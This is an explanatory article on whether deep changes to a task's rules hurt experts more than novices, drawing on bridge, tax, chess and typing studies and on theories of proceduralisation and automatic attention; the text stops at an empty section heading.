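# Why changing the deep rules of a task can hurt experts more than novices

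## What is a deep rule change, and what does it mean to be harmed more by it?

Psychologists who study expertise compare experts with novices, and most of their results favour the experts. A smaller group of experiments tests what happens when the task changes, and in some of these, researchers report that experts lose more of their performance than novices do. The best-known cases involve bridge players playing under changed rules and tax practitioners applying a ruling that conflicted with a habitual one. These results suggest that long practice fits a person so closely to one version of a task that a different version becomes harder. The same question arises for AI systems, which also acquire their skill by training on tasks with settled rules.

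Whether changing the deep rules of a task hurts experts more than novices depends a good deal on how we define "expert", "rule change" and "harm".

### Who counts as an expert

Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise as knowledge of one domain (a field such as chess or accounting) that a person gains through training or experience and that repeatedly produces better results. The results must be repeatable because a single good result can be luck. Chess masters clearly meet this definition, since they nearly always beat recreational players in tournaments.

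Many studies choose their experts by job title, reputation or years of service, which is easier but lets in people who are not especially good. K. Anders Ericsson notes in *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise* that people whom their peers regard as experts sometimes do no better than novices at the central tasks of their profession, such as picking stocks, treating psychotherapy patients and forecasting. In *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice on the Development of Superior Expert Performance*, Ericsson (2006) wrote that long experience is necessary for very high performance but does not always lead to it. For example, a doctor can spend ten thousand hours on elementary cases and stop improving early.

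An expert here is someone whose training or experience makes them reliably better at the usual tasks of the domain. Better performance is part of the definition because a rule change can't take away an advantage that a person never had. If a tax adviser with twenty years' experience does no better than a trainee on ordinary cases, her poor performance on an altered case doesn't help us judge whether expertise did any harm. "Novice" is a looser term. In most experiments, novices know the basic rules but have had far less practice.

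### Schemas and practised procedures

An expert has a schema, an organised body of knowledge about how the parts of a domain relate, including what causes what and which steps serve which goal. Larrick and Feiler illustrate this with a passage from a 1972 experiment by Bransford and Johnson. The passage describes arranging things into groups, taking care not to do too many at once, and eventually repeating the cycle. Most people remember little of it unless they learn beforehand that the subject is laundry. Then they remember the main steps in order, because they already have a structure to put them in.

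Experts' schemas tend to follow a problem's underlying structure and ignore its appearance. The National Academies Press's *How Experts Differ from Novices* describes a study in which physicists and students sorted problems by how they would solve them. The physicists grouped problems by principle, such as conservation of energy. The students grouped them by the objects mentioned, such as inclined planes, although two problems about inclined planes may need quite different solutions. This suggests that changing the objects would bother the physicists very little, while changing the principles would bother them a great deal. The chapter adds that experts know when a method applies as well as the method itself. A rule change can leave the method intact but make experts wrong about when to use it.

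Other expert knowledge is hard to put into words. Psychologists distinguish declarative knowledge, which a person can state ("check your blind spot before changing lanes"), from procedural knowledge, which is knowing how to do something. Proceduralisation is the process by which practice turns declarative knowledge into procedures a person can carry out without deliberate thought.

People can type well without being able to say where many of the keys are. *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard* (Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues, 2013) tested this. In one experiment, 100 people took a typing test and then had 80 seconds to fill in the letters on a blank keyboard. They typed 72 words a minute on average, with 94 per cent accuracy, but placed only about 15 letters correctly (Vanderbilt University, *Study gives new meaning to 'let your fingers do the walking'*, 2013). *Do you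 know where your fingers have been?* (2010) also found that people who had to imagine the keyboard misjudged the direction from one key to another by more than people who first typed the two letters.

Proceduralisation may not be the only way to acquire a procedure. In the usual account, learners begin with conscious rules and lose awareness of them with practice. Snyder and colleagues also had 24 skilled typists learn the Dvorak keyboard, which puts the letters in different places. Once the typists were reasonably proficient, they could locate only 17 letters on a blank Dvorak keyboard. The researchers concluded that typists never consciously memorise the layout.

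### Surface changes and deep rule changes

A deep rule change alters the structure of a task so that some strategies that used to be good become wrong. For example, if the keys on a keyboard swap positions along with their labels, the movement that used to produce an A might now produce a K. A surface change alters only how the task looks or what its parts are called, so good strategy stays the same. If the letters printed on the keys are replaced with a script the typist can't read, but every key still produces the same letter as before, a touch typist can carry on as usual because she doesn't look at the keys.

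*Learning to type with mobile keyboards* (Jiang, Jokinen and colleagues, 2022) measured how much rearranging the keys slows typing. Thirty people familiar with the standard layout typed sentences on a phone with one index finger. They typed 28.6 words a minute on the standard keyboard, 13.6 on one with shuffled letters, and 7.0 on one that reshuffled itself after every press. The same thirty people used all three keyboards, so the experiment shows how much their speed fell but not whether less practised typists would have lost less. A fall on one measure also need not appear on another. On the shuffled keyboard, people slowed down and became careful, so the rate of errors they made and then corrected fell from 9.4 to 4.6 per cent, while the rate of errors left in the text stayed near half a per cent.

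Whether a change is surface or deep depends on which strategies it invalidates, so the distinction is less tidy than the two keyboards make it look. For someone who types by hunting for each letter, unreadable labels ruin the only method they have, while rearranged keys with correct labels are a modest nuisance. The reverse is true for a touch typist. The same change can therefore be deep for one way of doing the task and not for another, and how much it visibly alters the task is a poor guide to its depth.

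An experiment by Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman, which Larrick and Feiler recount, illustrates the same point with professionals. Doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from an accurate written list of everything visible in the photograph, or from the list followed by the photograph. Junior doctors did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family practitioners and dermatologists did worse with the list, whether or not the photograph followed. The list seems to have disrupted the experienced doctors' routine of looking, which steered them to the relevant signs, even though the diseases were the same and the list could be called a change in presentation.

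Rule changes also vary in how deep they are. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which an experienced typist took longer to find two keys after they were swapped. Shuffling every letter disrupts typing far more, but spelling, proofreading and the habit of pressing one key at a time remain just as useful. An experimenter who calls a change deep should be able to name the strategies it disrupts and show that the experts were using them.

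### Larger drops, crossovers and recovery

On a test marked out of 100, experts might score 90 and novices 50 before a rule change, then 70 and 45 after it. The experts' drop is larger, at 20 points against the novices' 5, but they still lead by 25. If the experts had fallen to 40 instead, they would trail the novices by 5, a stronger result called a crossover.

A little algebra helps in reading such results. Write E₀ and E₁ for the experts' scores before and after the change, and N₀ and N₁ for the novices'. A larger drop means

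E₀ − E₁ > N₀ − N₁,

and rearranging the terms gives

E₀ − N₀ > E₁ − N₁.

The second line means only that the experts' lead has shrunk, so "experts lost more" and "the gap narrowed" are the same finding. A crossover requires E₁ < N₁. If the experts began ahead, a crossover always includes a larger drop for them, but they can have a larger drop without a crossover. A headline about experts suffering more may refer to either.

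Which group is harmed more can also depend on whether the loss is measured in points or as a percentage, so researchers should state which they used. Suppose the experts' score falls from 90 to 70 and the novices' from 50 to 35. The experts have lost more points (20 against 15) but a smaller share of their original score (22 per cent against 30). This problem doesn't arise in a crossover, where the experts start above the novices and end below them, because the experts have then lost more on both measures.

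Both measures describe performance at one point in time. A third, recovery, describes how performance changes afterward. Experts might drop from 90 to 40 in the first ten minutes under new rules and climb back to 80 within the hour, while novices rise from 45 to 55. A short test would show a crossover but miss how quickly the experts adapt. On the fixed shuffled keyboard, Jiang and colleagues found that typing speed rose within only twenty sentences, though it stayed far below the speed on the standard layout. They found no significant gain in speed on the keyboard that reshuffled after each press, as one would expect, since there was no new layout to learn. An experiment can therefore detect recovery only if the new rule stays fixed and the test lasts long enough.

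### Losing an advantage and being harmed

Experts' performance can drop more than novices' even when expertise does no damage. The clearest example comes from research on chess memory. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed chess positions for five seconds to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, then asked each to rebuild them from memory. With positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first attempt, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions, and skill no longer made any visible difference.

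Their explanation was that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, as single units. If short-term memory holds about five chunks and each contains four or five pieces, a master can remember most of a board. Random placement breaks up nearly all the chunks. In this experiment, it reduced the master's recall by roughly fourteen pieces and the beginner's by roughly one.

On the random middle-game boards, the master recalled one piece fewer than the beginner, 2 against 3. This is nominally a crossover, but there is too little data to rely on it, since there was only one master and each player saw only two such boards in the memory task. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) compares the result with twelve other experiments, and in all twelve the strongest group recalled more pieces from random boards than the weakest.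 If skill made no difference, the strongest would do better in at least 12 of 13 experiments less than twice in a thousand times. The advantage is small, which is why experiments with a handful of players had mostly failed to establish it. An extra 400 points on the Elo scale, the rating system for chess players, goes with recalling about one more piece on a random board and about five more on a real one.

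The pattern extends beyond chess. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 55 experiments from games, music, programming, sport and other fields. Experts recalled more of the scrambled material in 49 of them. In the studies that reported enough data, the average correlation between skill and recall was .41, or .29 after an adjustment for unpublished weak results. Chunking accounts for this as well. A random arrangement still contains a few familiar groups by chance, and people who know more groups notice more of them.

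So the masters' lead shrinks but does not become a deficit, and there is no sign that their knowledge misled them. If it had, one might expect masters to fill random boards with pieces remembered from real games. In the two experiments for which Gobet and Simon give error counts, masters misplaced an average of 2.4 and 1.0 pieces after a five-second look, and the weaker groups misplaced between 3.1 and 5.5. These differences are too small to be statistically reliable with that number of players. Scattering the pieces removed the regularities that made the masters' knowledge useful without making that knowledge wrong, so in that respect a random board is not a deep rule change.

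Earlier learning harms performance on a new task when it makes a person do worse than they would have done without it. This is called negative transfer. Researchers can't test the same person without that learning, so they use novices for comparison. A crossover is therefore much better evidence of harm than a larger drop, but harm can occur without a crossover. For example, old habits might lower an expert's score on the changed task by 10 points while the rest of her knowledge raises it by 35, leaving her well ahead of the novices.

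The kind of mistake people make can help separate the two. Larrick and Feiler describe a study by Castel and colleagues in which American football fans learned lists of animals. The fans were better at remembering animals that are also the names of professional teams, such as falcons and colts, but they also "remembered" panthers and eagles that had not been on the list. Their football knowledge caused these errors, and someone without it would have had no reason to make them. The equivalent error in a rule-change experiment is an expert making the move that the old rule would have rewarded.

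## What did the bridge and tax studies find?

In 1989, the psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg described an experiment, which they discussed again in chapters published in 1991 and 1992, in which expert and novice bridge players played against a computer under both the usual rules and altered ones. In 1991, Garry Marchant and three colleagues compared tax students with experienced practitioners. The bridge players had to cope with a changed game, while the tax participants had to decide whether a case they had just read applied to a new problem. Despite this difference, later writers often cite the two studies together as evidence that expertise makes people inflexible.

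### How a deal of bridge works

Four people play bridge in two partnerships, with partners sitting opposite each other, and each player receives thirteen cards. A deal has two stages, bidding and play.

In the bidding, players take turns to pass or bid. A bid names a number of tricks and either a trump suit, which beats the other three suits, or no trumps. The number counts tricks above six, so "two clubs" is an offer to win eight tricks with clubs as trumps. Each bid must outrank the one before it. From lowest to highest, the suits rank clubs, diamonds, hearts and spades, with no trumps above them all. The highest bid becomes the contract, and the partnership that made it tries to win at least that many tricks.

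The players then play their cards in thirteen tricks, each made up of one card from each player in clockwise order. Whoever leads may play any card, and the others must play a card of the same suit if they have one. The highest trump wins the trick, or the highest card of the suit led if nobody has played a trump. The winner leads to the next trick.

Because of that last rule, good players plan who will have the lead several tricks ahead. A low card can win a trick if nobody else has any cards left in its suit, but usually only if the player holding it leads it. Good players therefore sometimes play a high card just to get the lead.

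### What happened under the altered rules

Sternberg summarizes the experiment in *The Nature of Creativity* (2006), a review of his research on creative thinking. Under the usual rules, the experts did better than the novices. After a surface change, both groups played slightly worse but quickly recovered. After a deep change, the experts' play at first suffered more than the novices', but later recovered. He presumes that this happened because experts make more and deeper use of the game's existing structure, so they have more to rethink when it changes.

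The experts' trouble was specific to deep changes. In Sternberg's summary, surface changes, such as new names for the suits, hurt both groups only a little. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) report in *Inflexibility of experts* that changes to the game's appearance impaired the novices more. Both descriptions can be true, since one group may have lost slightly more than the other. Neither fits the explanation that experts did badly after a deep change simply because any strange version of a familiar game distracts people who have played thousands of deals. If that were the reason, surface changes should also have hurt the experts more than the novices.

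Sternberg's summary leaves out the number of players, their scores and the measure of performance. The measure matters because a researcher could reasonably count the tricks a player wins, the contracts they fulfil or the points they score. A player who bids too high and then plays the cards perfectly does well on the first measure and badly on the other two. Without the scores, readers can't tell whether the experts' larger loss was small or severe, or whether they also lost a larger share of their original performance.

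Sternberg says that the experts recovered "later", but not how many deals it took. He uses "quickly" only for the recovery from surface changes, which suggests that the experts took longer to adjust to the deep ones. He also doesn't say whether they returned to their old standard or regained only some of what they had lost. Either way, their play improved under the new rules, so they could still learn the altered game.

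### Which rule did the researchers change?

Accounts of the experiment disagree about which rule changed. Wiley (1998) writes in *Expertise as mental set* that the researchers changed the bidding procedure. In another account, they changed who leads to the next trick. Sternberg would be the obvious source, but he doesn't name the rule in his 2006 summary or in *Domain-Generality Versus Domain-Specificity of Creativity* (2009), where he repeats that summary almost word for word.

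Both versions could be right. In *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Kilov says the experiment tested various arbitrary rule changes, which could have included one to the bidding and one to the play. The retellings also draw on different publications. Wiley cites the 1989 account, Bilalić and colleagues cite those of 1989 and 1991, and Kilov cites the 1992 chapter, Sternberg and Frensch's *On Being an Expert*. That chapter cites a then-unpublished 1989 manuscript, *Expertise and flexibility*. Different write-ups may have stressed different conditions of the same experiment. This would explain the disagreement, but Sternberg's two summaries don't confirm it, so it remains unclear what the deep change was.

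The retellings differ on the results as well:

| Account | What changed | After a surface change | After a deep change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sternberg | The game's surface or its deep structure; no rule named | Both groups lost a little and quickly recovered | Experts lost more at first and later recovered |
| Wiley | The bidding procedure | Not described | Experts found it harder to adapt |
| Bilalić and colleagues | The game's appearance or its deep structure | Novices lost more | Experts had more trouble adapting but still outperformed novices |
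| Kilov | Various arbitrary rules | Not separated from deep changes | Experts generally suffered more from any rule change |

Kilov's version conflicts with Sternberg's only if "any rule change" includes surface changes, such as renaming a suit. Either way, Sternberg's version deserves more weight because he helped run the experiment. All four accounts agree that deep changes gave experts more trouble than novices.

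Bidding and play call on different skills, so it would still help to know which rule changed. In the bidding, partners can't show each other their cards, so they agree in advance on what some bids will mean. Many partnerships use a convention called Stayman. After one partner opens one no-trump, the other can bid two clubs to ask whether the opener holds four hearts or four spades. The opener bids two hearts or two spades to show four cards in that suit, or two diamonds to deny both.

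Stayman works because clubs are the lowest suit, which leaves room above two clubs for all three answers. If an experimenter reversed the order of the suits so that clubs ranked highest, the three usual answers would rank below two clubs, and the rules would forbid them. To name any suit, the opener would have to bid at the three level, which commits the partnership to nine tricks instead of eight. An expert who used Stayman out of habit would therefore push her side into a riskier contract. A novice who had never learned Stayman couldn't make that mistake, though he would probably make other mistakes.

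### How a changed lead makes a good play wrong

An altered rule about the lead would affect the play of the cards. Suppose that the highest card still wins the trick, but whoever played the lowest card leads to the next one. The following deal, invented for illustration, has three tricks left. There are no trumps, North and South are partners, and the players hold these cards:

| Player | Cards left |
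|---|---|
| West | Jack of spades, ten and nine of clubs |
| North | King of spades, three and two of diamonds |
| East | Five of spades, ace and king of diamonds |
| South | Ace and four of spades, queen of hearts |

West leads the jack of spades, North plays the king and East plays the five. South has to choose between the ace and the four. North's king is already winning the trick, so playing the ace looks like a waste.

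Under the usual rules, however, the ace is the right card because it wins the trick and gives South the lead. South then leads the queen of hearts and finally the four of spades. Each wins because nobody else has a card of that suit, so North and South take all three tricks. If South plays the four instead, North's king wins and North has to lead a low diamond. East wins that trick and the next with the ace and king of diamonds, so North and South take only one.

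Under the changed rule, the ace still wins the first trick, but East played the lowest card, so East leads next. East wins the second trick with a high diamond. North's diamond is the lowest card in that trick, so North leads the other diamond, and East wins again. North and South finish with one trick.

If South plays the four under the changed rule, North's king wins the trick, but South leads next because the four is the lowest card. South wins the second trick with the queen of hearts. North throws a low diamond on it, so North has to lead the other diamond and loses the last trick to East. North and South finish with two tricks.

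| South's card | Tricks under the usual rule | Tricks under the changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ace of spades | 3 | 1 |
| Four of spades | 1 | 2 |

An expert would probably see that the ace gains the lead, and so would do well under the usual rule. If she played it from habit under the changed rule, she would fall from three tricks to one. A novice who followed the simple advice not to waste an ace on a partner's king would go from one trick to two. The expert's error would also be a sign of negative transfer, since the old rule rewarded playing the ace.

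On this one deal, the expert ends up behind the novice. Over a whole session, though, much of what experts know would still apply. They would remember which cards had been played, work out who probably held the rest, and notice when a suit was about to run out. Once they stopped to think about the new rule, they could use the same skills to plan for it. These advantages could easily outweigh some bad plays made from habit.

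### The experts still played better than the novices

Bilalić and colleagues, citing Frensch and Sternberg's 1991 chapter, report that the experts still outperformed the novices in the modified game. The rule change therefore seems to have hurt the experts' play more than the novices', but not enough to make the experts worse than the novices.

In her survey of earlier research, Wiley says only that expert bridge players had a harder time adapting to the new version of the game. Readers could still come away thinking that the novices did better than the experts, because she discusses the study among cases in which a task runs against practised behaviour and novices can outperform experts.

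The experts' loss was greatest at first, and Bilalić and colleagues don't say whether the experts led throughout or only over the modified game as a whole. If the experts had trailed for the first two deals and led for the next ten, for example, they would still have outperformed the novices overall. The summaries don't report an early deficit like this, but they don't rule it out.

Bilalić and colleagues also object that bridge with different rules is a new game, in which bridge experts aren't experts. That objection is about how to interpret the larger drop, not whether it occurred.

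### What the tax participants had to do

The tax study tested analogical transfer, which means using the solution to one problem to help solve another with a similar structure. When the law doesn't clearly cover a client's situation, lawyers and tax advisers often look for a similar decided case and argue that the same reasoning applies.

Suppose, for example, that a business can usually deduct the cost of repairs from its taxable profit. A court then refuses the deduction to a shopkeeper who repainted her premises just before the shop first opened, because the painting was part of the cost of setting up the business. Next, a client asks about the cost of retiling a restaurant kitchen the week before its opening night. The two cases look different, but in both the work came before the business began trading, which was the court's reason for refusing the deduction. An adviser who applies the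 ruling will say that the tiles aren't deductible as a repair, while one who relies on the usual rule will say that they are.

*Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning* (Marchant, Robinson and colleagues, 1991) reports three experiments with similar tasks. The novices were students taking an introductory tax course, and the experts were experienced tax practitioners from multinational accounting firms.

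In Experiment 1, participants read a decided case and then worked on a target problem. Some read a case analogous to the problem, and others read an unrelated one. The second group served as a baseline for what people would conclude without a relevant ruling. Transfer is the percentage of people in the first group who reached the ruling's conclusion minus the percentage in the second. If 45 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second reached it, transfer would be 15 percentage points.

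In an experiment that many retellings leave out, Marchant and colleagues found limited transfer, and the practitioners were no better or worse than the students at applying the ruling to the new problem. We would expect the practitioners to have done worse if a practised rule always stopped experts from applying a ruling.

Marchant and colleagues chose their practitioners by occupation and experience, but those practitioners showed no advantage over beginners on this task, so it is unclear whether they should count as experts at it. They were no doubt better at many other parts of tax work. But the bridge experts had a measured lead that a rule change could reduce, and the practitioners in Experiment 1 had no such lead in transfer.

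### Aids that helped students and hindered practitioners

Since transfer was limited, Marchant and colleagues tried to increase it in Experiments 2 and 3. They used two kinds of aid.

One aid encouraged transfer-appropriate processing, which means studying material in the way one will later need to use it. Someone who will have to apply a ruling to new facts gains more from working out why the court decided as it did than from memorising the names and dates. The other aid provided several analogous cases instead of one. A reader who sees only the paint case may think that paint matters, but a second case, about new flooring in a dental surgery that hasn't yet opened, makes it easier to see that the timing matters.

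In both experiments, the aids increased transfer among the students and reduced it among the practitioners. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one thing (the aid) depends on another (experience). The researchers had expected the aids to help everyone.

Write S for the students' rate of transfer and P for the practitioners', with a 0 for people without an aid and a 1 for people with one. The interaction took this form:

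S₁ > S₀ and P₁ < P₀.

These two inequalities alone don't establish a crossover, but Experiment 1 found no difference between the groups without an aid. If the groups were again about equal before the aids in Experiments 2 and 3, so that S₀ ≈ P₀, then

P₁ < P₀ ≈ S₀ < S₁,

and the students with an aid did better than the practitioners with one. Wiley's description agrees with this. She writes that the expert accountants were less likely than the novices to apply correctly the information they had just read. So the tax study, unlike the bridge study, does seem to contain a case of novices outperforming experts, but only among people who had received help.

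When Marchant and colleagues looked more closely at the practitioners' responses, they found that the less experienced practitioners had behaved as originally expected. The poor results came from the more experienced ones. They concluded that a highly proceduralised rule, which the aids had made more salient, had interfered with the transfer.

The repair example suggests how studying a ruling more carefully could make someone less likely to apply it. The ruling on the shop is an exception to the usual rule that repairs are deductible, so understanding why the court refused the deduction means thinking about the usual rule and why it didn't apply. A student who learned that rule last month can treat it as one more fact about the case, but for an adviser who has applied it for fifteen years, thinking about it may set off the usual routine. The adviser then sees new tiles in the restaurant's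 kitchen and classifies the work as a repair.

The interaction is fairly solid, since it appeared in two experiments, but this explanation for it is less certain because it came from an analysis the researchers did after the result surprised them. When researchers look for a reason after seeing the data, they can divide up the participants in many ways, and some of those divisions will look meaningful by chance. In a stronger test, researchers would predict in advance that only practitioners above a certain level of experience would do worse, and would include a problem on which those practitioners had no practised rule that could interfere.

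Splitting the practitioners by experience does make the harm harder to blame on a general difference between people at university and people at work. Students and practitioners differ in age, income, motivation and familiarity with exams, any of which could affect how they respond to a researcher's aid. More and less experienced practitioners are much more alike, yet the harm appeared only among the more experienced ones.

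Marchant and colleagues cited Frensch and Sternberg's 1989 work as a demonstration of the same kind of inflexibility. The two sets of results came from different people doing different tasks, so the observations support each other. But the tax researchers already knew the bridge explanation when they interpreted their own surprising result, so the agreement between the two explanations is weaker evidence than if each team had reached its explanation independently.

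### A laboratory task and not a tax reform

Short summaries often misdescribe this study as being about a change in the law. Kilov, for example, writes that expert accountants were less adept than novices at using a new tax law that made an earlier rule on deductions obsolete. Wiley is more accurate in referring to information that the participants had just read, but she too says this information was about a tax law that disqualified certain standard deductions.

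Marchant and colleagues gave people a decided case to read and a problem to solve, and examined whether the case affected their answers. The experiment shows how people use an unfamiliar ruling soon after reading it, but it didn't follow accountants through a tax reform. When a legislature changes the tax code, accountants usually hear about it in advance. They attend courses, receive updated software, discuss difficult cases with colleagues, and may face consequences for their mistakes, all of which give an experienced accountant a chance to notice that an old habit no longer works.

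Saying only that experts did worse also leaves out the aids. In Experiment 1, the practitioners transferred the ruling as well as the students did. The harm appeared in the experiments where the researchers tried to help. This matters to someone designing a training course for accountants, because the short summary might lead them to make experienced staff study new rulings more intensively. The researchers tried something similar, and it made the most experienced practitioners less likely to use the ruling.

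The study also lacks the bridge experiment's before-and-after comparison, which showed players' performance falling from its level under the old rules. The tax study mainly compares people who received an aid with people who didn't. Marchant and colleagues therefore measured a loss of transfer due to the aid, and we can't infer from its size how much the practitioners would have lost if the law had changed.

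### The 1993 follow-up

Two years later, the same researchers reported that experienced professionals had used new rulings well. In the first study of *The Use of Analogy in Legal Argument* (Marchant, Robinson and colleagues, 1993), 63 graduate students and 38 experienced professionals read and analysed three tax cases before resolving a tax problem. In the control condition, none of the cases was related to the problem. In the treatment condition, one was unrelated, one resembled the problem only on the surface, and one shared only its structure.

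In the restaurant example, a surface match might be a case about a chef's wages in a restaurant kitchen. A structural match would be the case of the shop that its owner painted before opening. Both the students and the professionals showed high rates of transfer from the structural match and almost no transfer from the surface match.

The professionals' result fits the earlier research on physicists. The students' result is more surprising, since physics students went by surface features. The novices in 1991 were taking an introductory course, but these were graduate students, who may have known enough tax law to recognise which features of a case matter.

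The 1993 result limits what we can conclude from the 1991 study about whether experience hinders people. Experienced tax professionals don't generally ignore a ruling they have just read. They can analyse several cases, pick out the relevant one and apply it. We would also expect this if the trouble in 1991 came from a particular practised rule that conflicted with the ruling. The 1993 study would count against that explanation only if the case that matched the problem in structure had conflicted just as strongly with something the professionals did every day.

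The second study was larger, with 128 professionals and 146 students, who each read and analysed four tax cases. This time, the researchers varied the outcomes of the earlier cases to study pragmatic centrality, which is how much an analogy matters to the reasoner's goals. How much people drew on either the structural match or the surface match now depended on how that case had been decided. Transfer was greater when the outcome of the structural match agreed with the outcome people predicted for the problem. Marchant and colleagues concluded that in an adversarial field, practical considerations can override similarity.

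This suggests another possible reason for the experienced practitioners' behaviour in 1991. Tax advisers often argue for a client, and part of the job is to find reasons why an unhelpful ruling doesn't apply. A practitioner who reads that a court has refused a deduction may understand the ruling and still look for a way around it. The more carefully she studies the case, the more differences she will find between it and her client's situation. A measure of transfer would not distinguish this deliberate use of expertise from a practised habit that kept her from noticing that the usual rule no longer applied. The 1991 researchers favoured the habit explanation. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could ask the practitioners to explain their answers, or could use a ruling that contradicted their usual rule but helped the client. Practitioners who were arguing for the client would readily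 apply such a ruling, while those following a habit would still miss it.

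## Why would practice make a changed rule harder to follow?

Marchant and colleagues blamed a practised rule for the most experienced tax practitioners' poor results, but they did not explain how a habit can override a new rule that a person has just read and understood. Psychologists have offered three main accounts of what practice does. John Anderson describes it as turning stated rules into procedures that grow stronger with use. Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider describe it as training attention to respond automatically, and Gordon Logan describes it as building up a store of remembered answers. They developed these accounts mainly to explain why practice makes people faster and more accurate, but each also implies that a person who knows the new rule may still follow the old one.

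### How a stated rule becomes a procedure

In *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson (1993) describes a theory called ACT*, in which a beginner has only declarative knowledge and solves her first problems by recalling a similar example and working out how it applies. In doing so she forms condition-action rules, which Anderson calls production rules. A geometry student might acquire the rule that IF the three sides of one triangle match the three sides of another, THEN the triangles are congruent. She then no longer needs the example and applies the rule faster and more reliably.

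A skill consists of many such rules. Anderson estimates that a modest one-semester course in the programming language LISP requires about 500, and he found that students learned each independently. If bridge is similar, a changed rule would spoil some of an expert's procedures but leave many more intact. Bilalić and colleagues report that the bridge experts still outperformed the novices in the modified game, which would fit this account.

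Each production rule also has a strength, which grows with practice. When several rules match a situation, a stronger one is more likely to apply, although a weaker one sometimes does. Anderson uses this to explain why people make unsystematic errors on problems they usually get right.

The bridge deal from the previous section shows how an old procedure and a new rule can compete. South's partner is winning the trick with the king of spades. South holds the ace and the four, and wants the lead. Under the usual rules the winner of a trick leads to the next one, so an experienced player has a procedure like this:

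IF I want the lead, and I hold a card that would win this trick, THEN play that card.

Under the changed rule, whoever plays the lowest card leads next, so South needs a different procedure:

IF I want the lead, and I hold a card lower than any other in this trick, THEN play that card.

Both conditions are true. The ace would win the trick, and the four is lower than the jack, king and five already on the table. Both procedures therefore apply, but they lead to different cards.

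Suppose that a procedure's strength is the square root of the number of times a player has used it, and that its chance of applying is its share of the total strength. These formulas are simplifications, since Anderson says only that strength grows as a power function of practice and that the probabilities reflect it. Suppose also that an expert has used the old procedure 10,000 times, a novice has used it 100 times, and both have used the new one 25 times.

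| Player | Strength of the old procedure | Strength of the new procedure | Chance of playing the ace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100 | 5 | 100/105, or 95% |
| Novice | 10 | 5 | 10/15, or 67% |

The expert makes the wrong play more often, even though both players have practiced the new rule equally. The novice would have to use the new procedure 100 times before it applied half the time, and the expert would have to use it 10,000 times.

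Real players can do better than this, because they can stop and think. An expert who reminds herself of the new rule before each trick can work out the right card from it, as a beginner would. But that is slow, and she has to remember to do it when a much quicker procedure is ready to use.

Practice may also make it harder to see where the new rule fits. In later versions of Anderson's theory, as Bilalić and colleagues describe them, several simple procedures combine into one complex procedure. A novice might ask herself whether she wants the lead, then how a player gets the lead, then which of her cards would do it. An expert may look at the cards and go straight to the ace, skipping the second question, which is the one the new rule affects.

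Niels Taatgen, a researcher at the University of Groningen, used a computer model to study a related effect. He notes that transfer is generally believed to decrease with expertise, meaning that what people learn helps them less with other tasks as they become more skilled. His model simulates an experiment that Frensch, one of the bridge researchers, published in 1991. The type of training affected transfer after a longer training period but not after a short one. The model shows that merging procedures could produce this pattern, though other kinds of learning might too.

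### Why a surface change mostly does no harm

If the experimenter renames the spades "swords" and leaves the rules alone, the expert may hesitate over the name, but her ace still wins the trick and winning still gives her the lead. Her old procedure applies and still leads to the right action, so it doesn't conflict with the rules.

There is also little conflict when a task is too different to trigger the old procedure. Bridge players don't try to win tricks when they play chess, for example. The harmful case lies between these, when a task is familiar enough to trigger the old procedure but its structure makes that procedure wrong. *Production of Negative Transfer in a Problem Solving Task* reports an experiment on this case, in which 72 students solved two problems that looked alike but had different structures. For three pairs of problems, performance on the second was worse than when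 it was solved without the first.

Surface changes are mostly harmless, but they can disrupt procedures whose IF part depends on appearances, such as finding each letter on a keyboard by its label.

### Attention that goes to the old target

Shiffrin and Schneider distinguish controlled processing, which is slow and takes effort but is easy to redirect, from automatic processing, which is fast and nearly effortless but hard to alter or suppress. Processing becomes automatic through consistent practice, in which the same stimulus always requires the same response.

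Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, tested what happens when that consistency ends. The four participants saw four target letters before each trial. They then watched twenty displays, one after another, each showing two characters for a fifth of a second, and reported whether any target had appeared. For two participants, the targets always came from the consonants between B and L, and the distractors (the letters to ignore) from those between Q and Z. The other two had the reverse.

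At first the participants detected just over half of the targets. After about 900 trials they detected about 90 per cent, and they said they no longer needed to rehearse the target letters in their heads. After 2,100 trials the researchers swapped the target and distractor sets. They told the participants about the swap, and a tone sounded after every error.

Detection fell well below its level on the first day, when nobody had practised. People needed about 2,100 further trials to get back to 90 per cent, more than twice as many as the first time.

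This is unusually direct evidence of negative transfer. In the bridge and tax studies, researchers had to judge the effect of earlier learning by comparing experts with other people. Shiffrin and Schneider could compare each person's performance with their own before training. They also supplied all the practice themselves, which left little to chance about who became practised. The main limitation is that they tested only four people.

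After the switch, performance fell below the untrained level, which suggests that practice was now interfering with the task. Shiffrin and Schneider's explanation is that the old targets still attracted attention. People tried to search deliberately for the new targets, as beginners do, but their attention kept going to the old ones first. Another experiment supports this explanation. When a former target appeared in a position people had been told to ignore, it still made them miss a current target.

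Here, the person follows the new rule but does so badly because the old habit interferes, whereas the player in the bridge example applies the old procedure instead of the new one.

A second experiment used people who had already done roughly 20,000 trials of various kinds. In some of those trials, each person had always looked for digits among letters or always for letters among digits. When the researchers reversed which type each person looked for, the estimated chance of detecting both targets when two appeared fell from about 80 per cent to about 20 per cent, and it barely recovered over nearly 1,600 trials. Everyone had predicted that the switch would make no difference, and the result startled them.

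The same people also did trials in which a character could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next. Changing the characters from digits to letters, or from letters to digits, made almost no difference in those trials. So the harm came when a character that had always meant one thing began to mean the opposite, and didn't depend on the amount of practice alone. Many rules of a game or a profession are just as consistent, which is why people can learn to apply them without thinking.

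### Answers retrieved from memory

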